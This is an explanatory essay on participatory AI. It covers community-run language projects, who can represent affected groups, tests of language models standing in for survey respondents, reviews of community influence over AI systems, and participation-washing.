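None of the three gets most of its known funding from its own members. According to RNZ, New Zealand's public broadcaster, Te Hiku's main science grant runs for seven years from 2020. A project about Māori self-determination will therefore soon need the government to renew its support or another funder to replace it.

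Queer in AI dropped Google as a sponsor on ethical grounds in 2021, giving up $20,000 a year. In 2022 it received $78,000 from corporate sponsors and $13,711 in donations. Its accounts for that year still list $20,000 from DeepMind, which has the same parent company as Google. Savings make it easier to turn down a sponsor, and the group started 2022 with about $174,000. Ashwin and colleagues want independent funding for groups that monitor AI, because many now depend on the companies they are supposed to watch.

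### Power within the community

Critics of community control worry that it hands power to a community's most active members. Birhane and colleagues note that the word "community" can hide differences in power. In a volunteer group, people with spare time, good English and a reliable internet connection can gain influence without being elected. Only 33 of the more than 400 early participants in Masakhane contributed benchmarks. At Te Hiku, a handful of specialists decided that confusing *ko* and *kua* was tolerable, but speakers elsewhere in New Zealand might have disagreed.

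Each organisation has a partial answer. Masakhane published its agendas and let anyone submit a benchmark. Queer in AI keeps most discussions open and limits its administrators' terms. Te Hiku belongs to five tribes, whose elders helped set its purpose. Open discussion lets members see what leaders are doing, but it does not let them remove a leader. Te Hiku at least has identifiable owners to whom its managers must answer, whereas an unhappy member of Queer in AI can mainly argue, volunteer or leave. (Whether anyone can represent a whole community is a separate problem.)

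Companies and universities also concentrate power, usually in people the community cannot reach. That is a fair reply to anyone who would rather leave decisions to those institutions, but it does not help community members whose own leaders ignore them.

### The cost of restricting data

Restricted data can also slow other people's research. Someone building a recogniser for a related language might have to negotiate for recordings that they could have downloaded in minutes under an open licence. Outsiders also cannot check an accuracy figure without access to the test recordings. Te Hiku itself benefited from openness when it built its first recogniser with DeepSpeech, free software from Mozilla.

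*He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora* acknowledges another drawback. Communities that withhold knowledge to prevent exploitation may also keep it from their own people, so that it no longer passes from one generation to the next. This is a serious problem for Te Hiku, as 84% of the five tribes' members live outside the far north. Te Hiku responded by putting its archive on its own website, where those members could listen without the station giving the recordings to a large platform.

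The best reply to the complaint that the restrictions slow research is that many of the recordings might not exist without them. *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora* credits the station's success in gathering data partly to people's trust in its guardianship. The prize probably helped too, and nobody tested how many people would take part in the same campaign under an open licence.

Guardianship also allows sharing. The recording project has expanded to Hawaiian and Cook Islands Māori, according to the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. Keegan, a researcher who has worked on a Māori voice model, is discussing with three iwi how they could become its guardians. Telkom University reports that a Wellington company donated a year's hosting and computing power for the model. Other researchers will have to wait until the discussions with the iwi finish, and the model will need a new source of computing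 power after that year.

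## Who can speak for a community, and can a language model stand in?

Te Hiku Media is accountable to five tribes, but most affected communities have no owners, officers or membership list. Nobody keeps a register of the people a hiring algorithm has rejected, for example, so researchers have to find some of them, and where they look largely determines whom they hear from.

Kim, Balloli and colleagues (2025), in *RelAItionship Building*, examined how 37 AI projects recruited participants and interviewed five researchers who had done such recruiting. Researchers usually began the search for participants themselves, most often through an organisation such as a charity or advocacy group. They mainly recruited a system's intended users or the workers who produced its data. Several papers gave too little detail to tell how the project had found its participants.

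All five interviewees relied heavily on people they already knew. Approaching strangers worked less well. One interviewee's colleague emailed dozens of local non-profits and got no collaborations. Another interviewee said that an offer of money from an unfamiliar organisation can seem "like weird marketing research". The same interviewee said people may also refuse because of how the researcher's university has treated their community, but often approached strangers anyway because friends of friends tend to have the same interests.

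Kim and colleagues found their interviewees among researchers they already knew of, and acknowledge that this biased the selection. They did not interview community groups, so the study contains only researchers' guesses about why people do not reply.

Each way of recruiting misses somebody:

| Route | Tends to reach | Tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Personal contacts | People who already trust a researcher | People outside the researcher's circle |
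| Partner organisations | Members and clients | People who never asked for help |
| Open calls | People with spare time and an interest in the subject | People who do not know an algorithm affected them |
| Paid online panels | People who regularly take surveys | People who are offline, and very small groups |

A partner organisation can miss the people who were harmed most. Suppose an agency flags 1,000 benefit claimants for investigation and 300 of them give up their claims. If 5% of those who give up go to an advice charity, and 40% of the others do, the charity sees 15 people who gave up and 280 who did not, so only about 5% of the flagged claimants it sees gave up. A team that picks twelve of these clients at random has a 53% chance of meeting nobody who gave up. If the team could pick twelve at random from the agency's list of flagged claimants, and everyone agreed to take part, the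 chance would be about 1%.

Open calls can fail more visibly. *When no one shows up (at first)* (Munarini, 2025) describes workshops on fairness in automated hiring, including one for people aged roughly 18 to 35 who might face discrimination. A youth organisation helped advertise it on social media, and ten people registered. One person was there at the start, and three more arrived over the next forty minutes. Two of those three had not registered, so at least eight of the ten who had registered never came.

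Participants were unpaid, and Munarini could not send reminders because she had not collected contact details, to protect their privacy. The other workshops were part of larger events and drew more people. She turned the planned group exercises into a single conversation, which gave everyone more time to speak, and one participant later offered to help run the next workshop. It sounds like a good discussion, but it included only the young people who were interested and free that day.

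Project leaders usually choose the participants, as they did in 74 of the 80 AI projects that Delgado and colleagues reviewed. One researcher told the reviewers that "we just decided to start with the people we could easily contact", which left out the people the project most hoped to benefit.

### Resembling a community and acting for it

"Representative" means different things in statistics and in politics. A statistician calls a sample representative if it resembles the whole population. A political representative is someone people have chosen to act for them and can usually replace. Twelve claimants drawn at random might resemble claimants in general, but no other claimant has asked them to negotiate. The elected head of a claimants' union can negotiate for its members, even if she is older and much better informed than most of them.

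The kind of representation a project needs depends on the task. To estimate how many claimants lost money, researchers need a large sample that resembles the population, and twelve people are too few however carefully the team chooses them. To agree with the agency on who may reuse the data, researchers need people the claimants have authorized to speak for them. Even a perfectly representative sample of 2,000 would not have that authority.

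### People who stand in for others

Many projects rely on proxies, people who take part in place of others. Delgado and colleagues found teachers playing the part of children, actors playing patients to help design a counselling chatbot, and policymakers summarising what the public wanted. One company used employees who shared a background with its customers, although their recruiter admitted that tech workers are "strange in different ways".

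Good proxies know things that individual community members do not. A welfare adviser who has handled 300 fraud investigations knows which letters confuse people and which appeals succeed, while most claimants know only their own case. The adviser can also criticise the agency without risking a benefit payment. But she has never met the people who gave up without seeking advice, and she may not know what it is like to wait two months for money.

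Her interests may also differ from theirs, even if she acts in good faith. Her charity might depend on the agency for funding or information. She might favour a better appeals process, which needs advisers, over a change that makes most appeals unnecessary. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, note that carers and relatives of autistic people have often campaigned for medical treatment, while autistic people's own preference for accommodations and less stigma went neglected.

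Researchers who belong to the community can be proxies too. They may find it easier to win people's trust, and they can catch misunderstandings that outsiders would miss. But they also need to publish. Several of the researchers Kim and colleagues interviewed had to produce a technical contribution for their careers, but a community may need something more routine, such as a working complaints line.

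Some teams leave all contact with participants to specialists in user research. An AI researcher on one such project told Delgado and colleagues, "I hardly got to talk to them at all". The specialists decide whom to invite and pass on what they hear, so they can unintentionally give some people's views more weight than others'.

Sometimes a project cannot avoid proxies, for example when the people affected have died or are too young to legally decide for themselves. Researchers can still ask who chose the proxy, and ask the proxy to separate what community members have told her from what she thinks herself. If any members are reachable, the researchers can then check their conclusions with a few of them.

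### A model that reads people's answers

A language model can act as a proxy by processing what members of a community have said or by generating what they might have said. Felkner and colleagues tested the first, milder use, hoping to spare researchers from reading hundreds of painful survey answers. They gave GPT-3.5, a long-outdated OpenAI model, the answers behind WinoQueer and WinoSemitism. They asked it to turn each one into short phrases that would complete a sentence such as "All lesbians…".

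The test was easier than real use would be, because the researchers asked the model for as many phrases as a human coder had found in each answer. Even so, the model's wording exactly matched a human coder's for only 5.4% of the phrases from the LGBTQ+ survey and 18.1% of those from the Jewish survey.

Exact matching makes the model look worse than it was. If a human coder wrote "have mental health problems" and the model wrote "struggle with mental health", the match would be zero although the meaning is the same. Two human coders would often choose different words as well, and Felkner and colleagues do not report how often they would agree. An automatic score for similarity of meaning has the opposite fault, since two phrases can share most of their words and still contradict each other. The researchers therefore also judged every phrase themselves:

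| What the model produced | LGBTQ+ survey | Jewish survey |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 38.1% | Under half |
| Right meaning, wrong grammar | 21.6% | About 20% |
| The opposite of what the person wrote | 6.1% | 3.4% |
| A claim that was not in the answer | 31.3% | Nearly 20% |

So about 60% of the phrases from the LGBTQ+ survey had the right meaning, many times more than you would expect from the 5.4%. The remaining errors were serious. When some lesbians wrote about men catcalling them, the model produced "catcall others", which made the victims the culprits. Such reversals made up 29% of the phrases about lesbians, though there were few of these phrases (the percentages fit five out of 17).

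The invented claims were repetitive. When the model found no stereotype in an LGBTQ+ answer, it often supplied "are confused" or "are promiscuous", and for Jewish answers it often supplied "are greedy". These are real stereotypes, but those respondents had not reported them. The model was replacing what a person wrote with what people commonly say about the group, which defeats the purpose of asking community members.

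Felkner and colleagues also built complete benchmarks from the model's phrases and used them to score the same 20 language models. If both versions of a benchmark measured the same thing, a model that scored high on one should score high on the other. R², the share of the variation in one set of scores that the other set accounts for, was 0.73 for the antisemitism benchmark but only 0.14 for the LGBTQ+ one.

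A current model would probably make far fewer of these mistakes, because the correct answer is in the text it is given. A team that uses one can have community members check a sample, especially for reversals, which are easy to miss because most of the words are right.

### A model that makes up the answers

To simulate participants, researchers describe a person to a model ("a blind woman living in America") and ask it to answer as she would. There may be no text from the community to check the answers against.

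Wang and colleagues tested four models this way in the summer of 2023, including GPT-4. They compared the output with answers from 3,200 people, covering 16 identities. Some people answered as themselves, and others tried to answer as a member of a group they did not belong to. For each identity, they checked whether the model's answers were closer to those of the members or those of the outsiders imitating them.

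Wang and colleagues made 24 comparisons per identity (four models and six measures of similarity) of answers about what it is like to belong to the group. The models were significantly closer to outsiders than to members in 18 of the 24 for people with impaired vision and in 16 for non-binary people. When GPT-4 gave a visually impaired person's opinion on immigration, it wrote about being unable to see pictures of crowds at the border, which is how a sighted person might imagine blindness. Wang and colleagues suggest that this happens because training text seldom identifies its author, so a passage that mentions "a blind person" may well be by someone who can see.

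The models' answers also varied less than people's. Across 100 answers to a question, GPT-4 typically covered only three of the five possible positions. Raising the setting that controls randomness turned the text into gibberish before the answers became as varied as people's. Using a name typical of a group instead of a label such as "Black man" often brought the answers closer to those of Black participants. In labelling tasks, such as judging whether a post is toxic, Wang and colleagues found no clear sign that the models imitated outsiders.

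The best evidence for simulation comes from Park and colleagues, who interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each. They gave a model each person's transcript and had it answer a long social survey as that person. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) reports an accuracy of 85%. Because people do not answer surveys consistently, Park and colleagues calculated this figure by dividing the model's raw accuracy by each person's agreement with their own answers two weeks later. If someone repeated 80% of her answers and the model matched 68% of her answers, its score would be 68/80, or 85%.

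Models given only people's demographic details scored 71%, according to *AI-generated survey data*, a summary of research on the subject. The two-hour interview therefore made a difference, but each simulated person depended on a real one who had agreed to be interviewed. The method might let researchers ask an interviewee fewer questions later, but it cannot supply the views of people nobody has interviewed.

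Most simulations use only demographic details, an approach that remains unreliable even with newer models. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) tested four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, against a lookup table that returns the most common answer among real people with the same characteristics. On American social attitudes, the table was right 58.9% of the time, and the best model did no better. On a survey of values in 63 countries, the table was right 38.8% of the time and the best model 27.7%.

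The models were much better at reproducing the overall spread of answers, especially when asked for percentages directly. That can hide a serious error. Suppose half of a population trusts banks, and it consists of two equally large groups:

| | Group A trusts banks | Group B trusts banks | Everyone | Variation explained by group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 55% | 45% | 50% | 1% |
| Simulated people | 90% | 10% | 50% | 64% |

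The last column is a statistic called eta-squared:

η² = variation between groups / total variation

The simulation in this invented example gets the overall figure exactly right but caricatures both groups. Similarly, Chen and colleagues found that political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% of the variation in the models' answers. Larger models exaggerated this link at least as much as the smallest one.

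Polling organisations have found similar problems. In a Pew Research Center report, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, Smith (2026) found that simulated respondents estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for Black adults and Republicans. A companion report, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, adds that the simulated responses made some opinions look nearly universal. FlowingData's *Real polling asks real people unlike synthetic sampling* (2025) describes an earlier comparison by Verasight, a polling firm that sells surveys of real people. The average error was about 8 percentage points for major demographic groups and reached 15 for Black respondents.

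Wang and colleagues found that simulated members of a group vary too little, and Chen and colleagues found that models exaggerate the differences between groups. Both can happen at once if every simulated member of a group gives the same stereotyped answer. But *Population Fidelity* (2026) finds that models sometimes shrink the differences between groups instead, depending partly on whether researchers read off the model's word probabilities or let it write full answers. With both methods, models rarely identified correctly which groups resemble each other.

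These results could improve. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026) cites work in which training a model on real survey answers cut the gap between model and human responses by up to 46%. But Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* reports that neither a better model nor more information about each person reliably helped. Gallup, another polling organisation, is testing simulated people built from interviews and plans to check how well they reproduce differences between demographic groups.

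For now, a model can roughly predict how a large population would answer a multiple-choice question. Fairness researchers mostly want to know how a particular group differs from everyone else, and models are worst at predicting that. All the survey tests also use questions that somebody already thought to ask. In Ohio, residents explained that they did not answer the door to census workers. A good model might suggest that explanation, but researchers would still have to ask residents whether it was true.

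### Predicting a decision and making one

Suppose a future model has none of these faults and can predict with 99% accuracy whether a Māori speaker would let a company use her recordings. A prediction of "yes" would still not give the company permission. The prediction could be wrong, or she might have wanted to set conditions, talk to her relatives first or ask for more money. Even if she would certainly have agreed, the company could not use the recordings until she did, just as a surgeon cannot operate on a patient merely because the patient would probably sign the consent form.

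The computer scientist Ben Recht (2026), in *Frontiers in Making up People*, draws a related distinction between predicting an election and holding one. A forecaster can predict an election without talking to any voters, and nobody objects if the forecast is good. But when people vote, they are deciding something as well as revealing what they think.

People can authorise a model to act for them, as the participants in WeBuildAI did when they chose which model would vote on food donations in their name. One of them chose his own scoring rule over a model that predicted his answers better. Only the rule had authority to vote for him, because he had chosen it.

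A model's authority to speak for someone should not be permanent. Delgado and colleagues warn that a model of a person's preferences becomes outdated as the person changes their mind. Participants keep control over the decision if they can inspect, retrain and withdraw the model. Otherwise, a model they trained once, three years ago, may produce a vote they no longer agree with.

British health researchers are already arguing about whether a language model can stand in for a community. A system called Panelyze, built on Anthropic's Claude, creates imaginary patients from groups that research panels often lack and has them discuss a project. Its developers present it as a first step before researchers consult real people. *Do Androids Dream of Lived Experience* objects that the groups Panelyze imitates have not consented, are not paid and gain no influence, and that researchers miss what they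 would learn from people who disagree with them. The paper argues that more accurate imitation would not solve these problems. Most of the people who wrote the paper work in patient involvement, so the software threatens part of their job, but the objection would be just as strong if a patient made it.

A busy researcher might otherwise consult no one. A simulated panel could at least point out a confusing sentence in a leaflet, which is a reasonable use if real patients still see the leaflet afterwards. The danger is that a real panel will seem extravagant next to a cheap simulated one. Wang and colleagues cite a similar warning about voting, that once people's choices are easy to predict, letting them decide for themselves will seem expensive.

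Other researchers use simulated people only for preparation. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) uses them to check whether different groups would interpret a survey question the same way, before real people answer it. *Inspectable LLM-Simulated Participants for Qualitative Interview Rehearsal* (2026) lets researchers practise their interviews and follow-up questions. A team studying fraud investigations could fix its clumsiest questions this way and waste less of the claimants' time. If the simulation misses a problem, claimants can still point it out when they take the survey.

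## How much say do communities get in practice?

Te Hiku Media's language specialists could stop the release of a new version of their speech recogniser if they disliked it. Few communities have that kind of control over an algorithm. Three reviews published between 2023 and 2026 give some idea of how much say communities usually have, though two of them seem at first to contradict each other.

### Eighty research papers

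Delgado and colleagues searched leading AI conferences and the ACM Digital Library, a large archive of computing research, for papers that mentioned both AI and a term such as "participatory design" or "co-design". They kept 80 that described designing an AI system with participatory methods and excluded those that only recommended or criticised participation. Two of the researchers then classified each paper using their grid of four questions and four modes.

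| What participants did | Papers (of 80) |
|---|---|
| Helped shape the user interface | 80 |
| Helped shape the system's scope and purpose | 8 |
| Gave input on the model itself | 8 |
| Took part more than once | 18 |
| Took part throughout the project | 3 |
| Discussed early on how they would take part | 0 |
| Could rule out using AI | 0 |

The interface includes the explanation that comes with a system's output. At a benefits agency, claimants with a say over the interface could improve the letter people get when a model flags their claim. With a say over the model, they could also discuss which facts count against a claimant and how high a score has to be before an investigator calls.

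Researchers' contact with communities was usually brief. In 68 of the projects, researchers asked people about their preferences or values through surveys, interviews, role-play and similar methods, and in 57 of those they asked only once. Researchers in only six projects built a relationship with a community that then helped choose the participants.

A team whose participants rejected the system would have had no AI design to write about, so its paper would probably not have been among the 80. This makes the zero for ruling out AI weaker evidence that communities lack a say. The search did not exclude projects that let people discuss the model, so the low figure for those projects is more informative. But the reviewers could count only what the papers reported, and a team that changed a cut-off after talking to participants might not have mentioned it.

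### 131 projects on a map

*Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) describes an online atlas of 131 participatory AI projects around the world. The atlas combines 95 projects from an earlier review with cases Mushkani added from research and practice. To be included, a project had to involve an AI system and have a documented way for affected people, their representatives or frontline staff to influence decisions about that system. User testing alone did not qualify.

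Mushkani recorded every stage at which people took part, so one project can appear in several rows:

| Stage | Projects (of 131) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Problem formulation | 85 | 65% |
| Governance | 72 | 55% |
| Evaluation | 57 | 44% |
| Data collection | 37 | 28% |
| Deployment | 33 | 25% |
| Design | 24 | 18% |
| Model training | 16 | 12% |
| Model development | 9 | 7% |

People helped define the problem in 65% of the projects Mushkani reviewed, but helped shape the system's scope and purpose in only 10% of the papers Delgado and colleagues reviewed. Much of this gap probably comes from the reviews' different rules for what to include. Suppose 1,000 projects call themselves participatory, 100 of them let people influence decisions, and people help define the problem in 65 of those 100. An accurate review would report 6.5% if it covered all 1,000 projects and 65% if it covered only the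 100.

The two reviews also covered different kinds of projects. Mushkani concentrated on public, civic and humanitarian work, and classed 39 of the projects as community-led. A community that starts its own project usually defines the problem in doing so. In the research papers, participation mostly began after the team had decided what the system was for.

The categories also do not quite match. Mushkani's figure shows that people took part in formulating the problem, but the project may have qualified because of influence at another stage. That influence may have been held by caseworkers rather than families, since frontline staff count. A city can qualify by listing an algorithm in a public register that describes how officials oversee it, even if no resident has ever used the register to change anything.

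The reviews found similar rates of participation in work on the model itself, where they can be compared. About 10% of the papers Delgado and colleagues reviewed gave people any input on the model, and Mushkani recorded participation in model development in 7% of projects and in training in 12%. The two collections are so different that selection alone is unlikely to explain the agreement. This matters because modelling decisions can affect people as much as the choice of problem. In Allegheny County, for example, a household's risk label depended on its highest-scoring child.

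Neither review shows how much say communities have over AI in general. Most AI projects never claim to be participatory, so they appear in neither collection, and the share of all projects that give people a say is presumably much lower than in the reviews. The reviews also miss some real influence, such as when a tenants' group persuades a landlord to drop a screening program but never writes about it. Mushkani searched mainly in English and German, and about half the projects are in North America or Europe. Mushkani warns that the atlas is not a census and marks 24 of its records as needing further review. Both reviews rely on documents, mostly by the people who ran the projects, and neither involved asking participants whether they had the influence described.

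### Looking for good practice

In *Participatory AI Justice in HCI*, Lupetti, Zaga and Cila (2026) set out to learn from good examples rather than measure typical ones. HCI, or human–computer interaction, is the study of how people use and design technology. The researchers searched the ACM Digital Library for work from January 2019 to July 2025 that contained the phrase "participatory AI" and had both "design" and "justice" in its abstract. They found 202 articles, narrowed these to 65 by reading titles and abstracts, and kept 26 after closer reading.

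Even in this favourable selection, only four articles described a partnership so equal that it was hard to tell the researchers from the participants. One concerned "smart" streetlights in San Diego. A researcher sat on the steering committee of a local coalition, and community members contributed directly to the research. Together they held a hackathon and made mock-ups of what people might build with the streetlights' data. The coalition valued the mock-ups less for their ideas than as a way to show residents what was wrong with the city's use of the data.

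Lupetti and colleagues classify 18 of the 26 articles as focused on defining the problem. At least five of the 18 are essays or theoretical frameworks about where participation *should* happen, so the 18 cannot all be counted as projects where it did, or used as support for Mushkani's figure. The articles also tended not to explain how participation worked, so Lupetti and colleagues often had to infer it. They conclude that participatory AI aimed at justice is still more an ambition than a reality, but acknowledge that community and activist groups do a lot of work that never appears in academic journals.

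An older review by Corbett and colleagues reached a similar conclusion. It placed recent projects on Arnstein's ladder of participation and found that most only informed or consulted people, according to *Participatory AI* (2025), a paper on the Scandinavian tradition.

### Money, deadlines, targets and law

Delgado and colleagues also asked researchers what had held them back. They invited 23 people who had written papers in their collection to an interview, and 12 agreed. Seven worked at universities, three at companies, one at a non-profit and one in the public sector. Several felt guilty about how little they had managed.

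For academics, building relationships with communities took longer than their funding lasted. One had started a multi-year project in the hope of finding outside funding later. If the money runs out, the researchers may have to leave, and participants who gave their time can end up with nothing. Universities also expect quick publications, which academics need to get tenure and fund their students. Some projects have to fit into a single semester.

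In other organisations, managers set numerical targets, and project teams had to show that their work helped meet those targets. One interviewee described having to "fight more with management" to prioritise participants' interests. Another had to include extra people because of the business's needs, and a third had to include the project's sponsors. An interviewee who wanted participants to be able to change a product's direction had become "a little jaded" about companies' willingness to let them.

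The law can also exclude the people with the most at stake. An academic working on social welfare pointed out that children are affected but cannot legally make the decisions. The same interviewee listed others who had to be consulted, including state departments, courts, lawyers and the IT firms that agencies hire. Each had a legitimate interest, but this makes a family only one of many parties, and probably the least powerful.

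Participants were asked about the interface rather than whether to build the system, more likely because someone had already decided to build it than because time was short. A two-hour meeting could have covered either question. Interviewees said that participants could often discuss how an organisation would use AI, but not whether it would. Shortage of time can explain why so many projects met participants only once, and more money would pay for more meetings. But participants still wouldn't have a say in whether to build a system unless funders and managers were willing to involve them before approving it.

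These accounts come from people who ran the projects and had some reason to blame their circumstances. But community-run organisations, which depend on grants and tired volunteers, face similar constraints. Lupetti and colleagues suggest forming long-term alliances with community groups so that the work does not depend on one academic's contract. They cite a project with working-class Detroit residents, whose team included community leaders and activists as well as academics. Such alliances could help with funding gaps and staff turnover, but they would help less when a company has already chosen its product.

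### A model for everyone

Most of the systems in these reviews do one job, so researchers can work out whom they affect. But many newer products start from a foundation model, a large model that a company trains without a particular use in mind. Other organisations adapt it for tasks such as tutoring, detecting fraud and writing medical notes. The same model may affect pupils, borrowers and patients in dozens of countries, who have too little in common to form a single affected community.

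*Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* (Suresh, Gray and colleagues, 2024) reviews how developers and researchers have tried to involve the public. The most common method was to have people compare two of a model's answers and pick the better one. The developer trains a second model to predict these choices, then uses its predictions to reward the main model for answers people would prefer. The people are usually crowdworkers or contractors, and the developer decides what "better" means. Suresh and colleagues class this as consultation.

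Other projects asked the public for rules. In 2023 the AI company Anthropic had a representative sample of 1,000 US adults vote on principles for a chatbot and suggest their own. The company trained a model to follow the principles with high agreement and dropped more divisive ones, such as those on whether to put the individual or the collective good first.

Requiring high agreement can override a small group, as a majority vote among annotators can. A group that makes up 1% of the population would have about ten people in a sample of 1,000. If all ten wanted a rule against a particular stereotype but the other 990 were indifferent, the rule would not reach high agreement.

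Developers also recruit outside experts for "red teaming", which means trying to make a model misbehave. OpenAI announced a network of such experts in 2023. The experts may discuss their findings with the developers at length, but the developers decide how to respond. Tests designed by communities have the same limit. The disabled contributors to DisaBench could veto a category of harm in the test, but they could not block the release of a model that failed it.

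Suresh and colleagues call this limit the "participatory ceiling" and think it has two causes. The first is that a few organisations control these models, because only they have the data and computing power to train them. Most are companies that answer to shareholders, have little legal liability for what customers do with a model, and might face public criticism from a community advisory board. The second cause is that a model meant for every use gives people little to discuss. A teacher can only guess whether an AI should value respect above clarity, but can draw on years of experience when asked about a tutoring program for their own class.

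Making a model's code and data public would help outsiders inspect it, but Suresh and colleagues doubt that this would remove the limit on how much say communities get. Someone still has to coordinate the training, and few organisations can afford to run the largest models. But openness can help people who build their own tools, as it helped Te Hiku.

In *Bringing AI Participation Down to Scale*, Moats (2024) makes a similar criticism of Democratic Inputs to AI, OpenAI's grant programme for new ways to collect public views. The programme was based on the assumptions that the aim was to extract abstract principles, that people should agree on them, and that participants should represent the public. Moats would rather have specific communities bring concrete problems and have a stake in the outcome, including ownership of data or models.

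### Is scale the problem?

It would be easy to conclude that participation only works for small systems. Young, Ehsan and colleagues (2024), in *Participation versus scale*, disagree. They identify three tensions between participation and commercial AI:

- Companies develop AI centrally, while participatory projects spread the work and the decisions among many people.
- Companies deal with "calculable" publics, such as all users under 25, whom they can pick out from data. Participatory projects work with people who identify themselves as a group, as the Uber drivers did.
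- Companies tend to value public input for what it does for the product, while participatory projects also value it for its own sake.

Young and colleagues argue that these tensions come from choices about how to spend money. Commercial AI needed enormous investment in infrastructure to become large, and participation would need its own investment. Even modest infrastructure can help a great deal, as Masakhane's volunteers showed with shared tutorials and free computing.

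This argument works better for some of the tensions than for others. Money can pay for meeting places, interpreters, and staff who keep in touch with hundreds of groups, but it cannot make a company give those groups a vote. Young's *Participatory AI Begin with the Most Affected People* replies that firms and governments would benefit from listening, because communities would direct them to real problems. That is sometimes true, but a community may also want a company to stop selling something profitable.

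### A layer in between

Suresh and colleagues propose putting participation between the base model, or "foundation", and the finished product. A "subfloor" built on the foundation serves one field, such as healthcare or finance, and a "surface" built on the subfloor is one tool in one place. Their example is software that writes notes from the audio of a medical appointment.

| Layer | What it covers | Example |
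|---|---|---|
| Foundation | A general-purpose model | A company's model for turning speech into text |
| Subfloor | Shared data, tests and rules for one field | Patient groups pool recordings of their communities' speech and decide which errors to test for |
| Surface | One tool in one setting | Patients and staff at a clinic decide whether they want the software |

If the software often misunderstands African American patients, the company may not know, and a single clinic may have too few recordings to find out. At the subfloor, an organisation in a mostly Black community could collect speech and ask Black midwives which mistakes would be dangerous in maternity care. A group of Asian American immigrants could do the same for other accents and for mental health. The two groups could adapt a shared model together and keep testing it. If 40 clinics each needed 50 hours of one community's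 speech, they would need 2,000 hours of recordings working separately, but only 50 if they shared one set.

Each clinic would still make its own decision. Its patients might accept the test results but not want a computer listening in the room. If a clinic did adopt the software, a patient there could opt out.

A subfloor does not have to own any data. In another of Suresh and colleagues' examples, banks use a language model to spot card fraud, and it wrongly declines payments from some groups more than others. Banks rarely let outsiders examine such systems, but customers from those groups could make test purchases, and others could report problems to a hotline. Working groups of customers and advocates would look for patterns and write guidance, perhaps through the council that already sets security standards for card payments. This would catch some discrimination that no single customer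 could prove, though the banks could ignore the guidance unless the council or a regulator enforced it.

All these examples are hypothetical, and Suresh and colleagues acknowledge several difficulties. An adapted model can inherit the base model's faults, and it is unclear who would be responsible for the resulting harm. A subfloor that tried to serve all English speakers would be about as remote as the company. The work would also fall partly on people who already have too much to do. Suresh and colleagues' main hope for influencing the company itself is collective action, because a developer can ignore one clinic or writer more easily than a large part of an industry.

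### Trying it in journalism

Several of the same researchers have since tried to apply the idea to news. Developers have trained language models on journalists' work, often without asking or paying, and news organisations now use those models to do parts of journalists' jobs. In *Ownership, Not Just Happy Talk*, Tseng, Young and colleagues (2025) worked with a product manager at a national news organisation and planned to build a working demonstration of a model that journalists would control.

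They put the demonstration aside when they realised how little they knew about what newsrooms would agree to. Instead they interviewed 20 people, including reporters, editors, executives and union organisers. They showed each one an invitation to join an invented "Newsroom Tooling Alliance", explained that it was not real, and asked what was wrong with it.

Interviewees were under pressure to publish more with fewer staff, which made AI attractive, but they worried about losing control to the companies that sell it. Some of the sharpest complaints came from smaller newsrooms. Tech Policy Press' *Could an Alliance of News Organizations Build an LLM for Journalism* quotes one respondent who hated that *The New York Times* could make a deal with OpenAI while OpenAI took the respondent's own work. An alliance might give small newsrooms more bargaining power, but large ones that can negotiate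 alone have less reason to join. Tseng and colleagues proposed how such an alliance and its model might work but did not build the model.

The next step was a workshop at Brown University in April 2026 for about 40 journalists, researchers, technologists and organisers. Participants were interested in tools that newsrooms could share, such as LibreChat, according to *Flipping the Script on AI in Newsrooms* (2026) from Brown's Center for Technological Responsibility, Reimagination and Redesign. LibreChat is a free chat program that a newsroom can connect to its own archive and give its own instructions. It is much easier to adopt than a purpose-built model, but the newsroom controls only the archive and the instructions, and the language model can still come from a large company.

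Other work in journalism also consists of tests and plans. *Towards Real-World Validity in Generative AI Benchmarks* (2025) is about tests designed around what journalists need from AI, and *Gradual Voluntary Participation* (2026) offers a framework for involving people in governing AI.

The most concrete results so far have come from ordinary union bargaining. The president of the NewsGuild, a union for media workers, told the workshop that the union had won terms on AI in 67 collective agreements. Some allow AI to assist journalists but not to generate original work. Suresh and colleagues had suggested that the same union could host a shared collection of articles that AI companies would have to pay to use. The agreements instead limit how an employer uses a model, and leave the developer free to train it as before. Still, a signed agreement is binding on the employer, not just advice,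 which puts these journalists in a stronger position than most participants in the 80 research papers.

The agreements protect journalists as workers. The people journalists write about are also affected, for example when an AI summary of a killing repeats a headline that blames the victim, but they don't belong to the union and have no say in the bargaining.

Newsroom-owned models remain a longer-term prospect. The workshop's organisers think they may become more viable once unions, professional associations or new coalitions are strong enough to support them. The NewsGuild's president asked whether enough newsrooms would join to make the effort worthwhile, which is still unknown.

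## When does participation harm people or serve as cover?

Unlike the NewsGuild's agreements, which bind employers, most participation is not binding, yet an organisation can still cite it as proof that it listened. Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, warned AI researchers against "participation-washing", which they had already seen in international development, philanthropy and city planning. Birhane and colleagues give two older examples. A French poster from May 1968 conjugates the verb "participate" from "I participate" onwards and ends with "they profit". In the 1920s, British colonial officials ruled parts of Africa through local chiefs, which let them present colonial rule as a kind of participation.

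### Work, consultation and justice

Sloane and colleagues describe three forms of participation. One is participation as work, in which people help improve a machine-learning system, often without consent or pay. Examples include photographers whose pictures ended up in ImageNet and anyone who sorts photos to pass a website's security check. Many of these people do not know they are taking part, but Sloane and colleagues call it participation to make the point that companies owe them something.

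Participation as consultation consists of short projects, such as a workshop or a hackathon. Some cities require workshops before approving a development. Sloane and colleagues warn that these can become performances in which experts listen politely and then carry on as planned.

Participation as justice is a long partnership that benefits both sides. In Suresh and colleagues' summary, communities help decide whether to build a model as well as how to build it.

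The first two forms can pass for the third because they leave similar evidence. A single workshop and a five-year partnership can both produce a group photograph, an attendance count and a grateful quotation. This becomes easier as a product spreads to new places. If a company consults tenants in one city about a screening program and then sells it in fifty, the tenants in the other 49 have had no say, but the company can still mention the consultation in its brochure.

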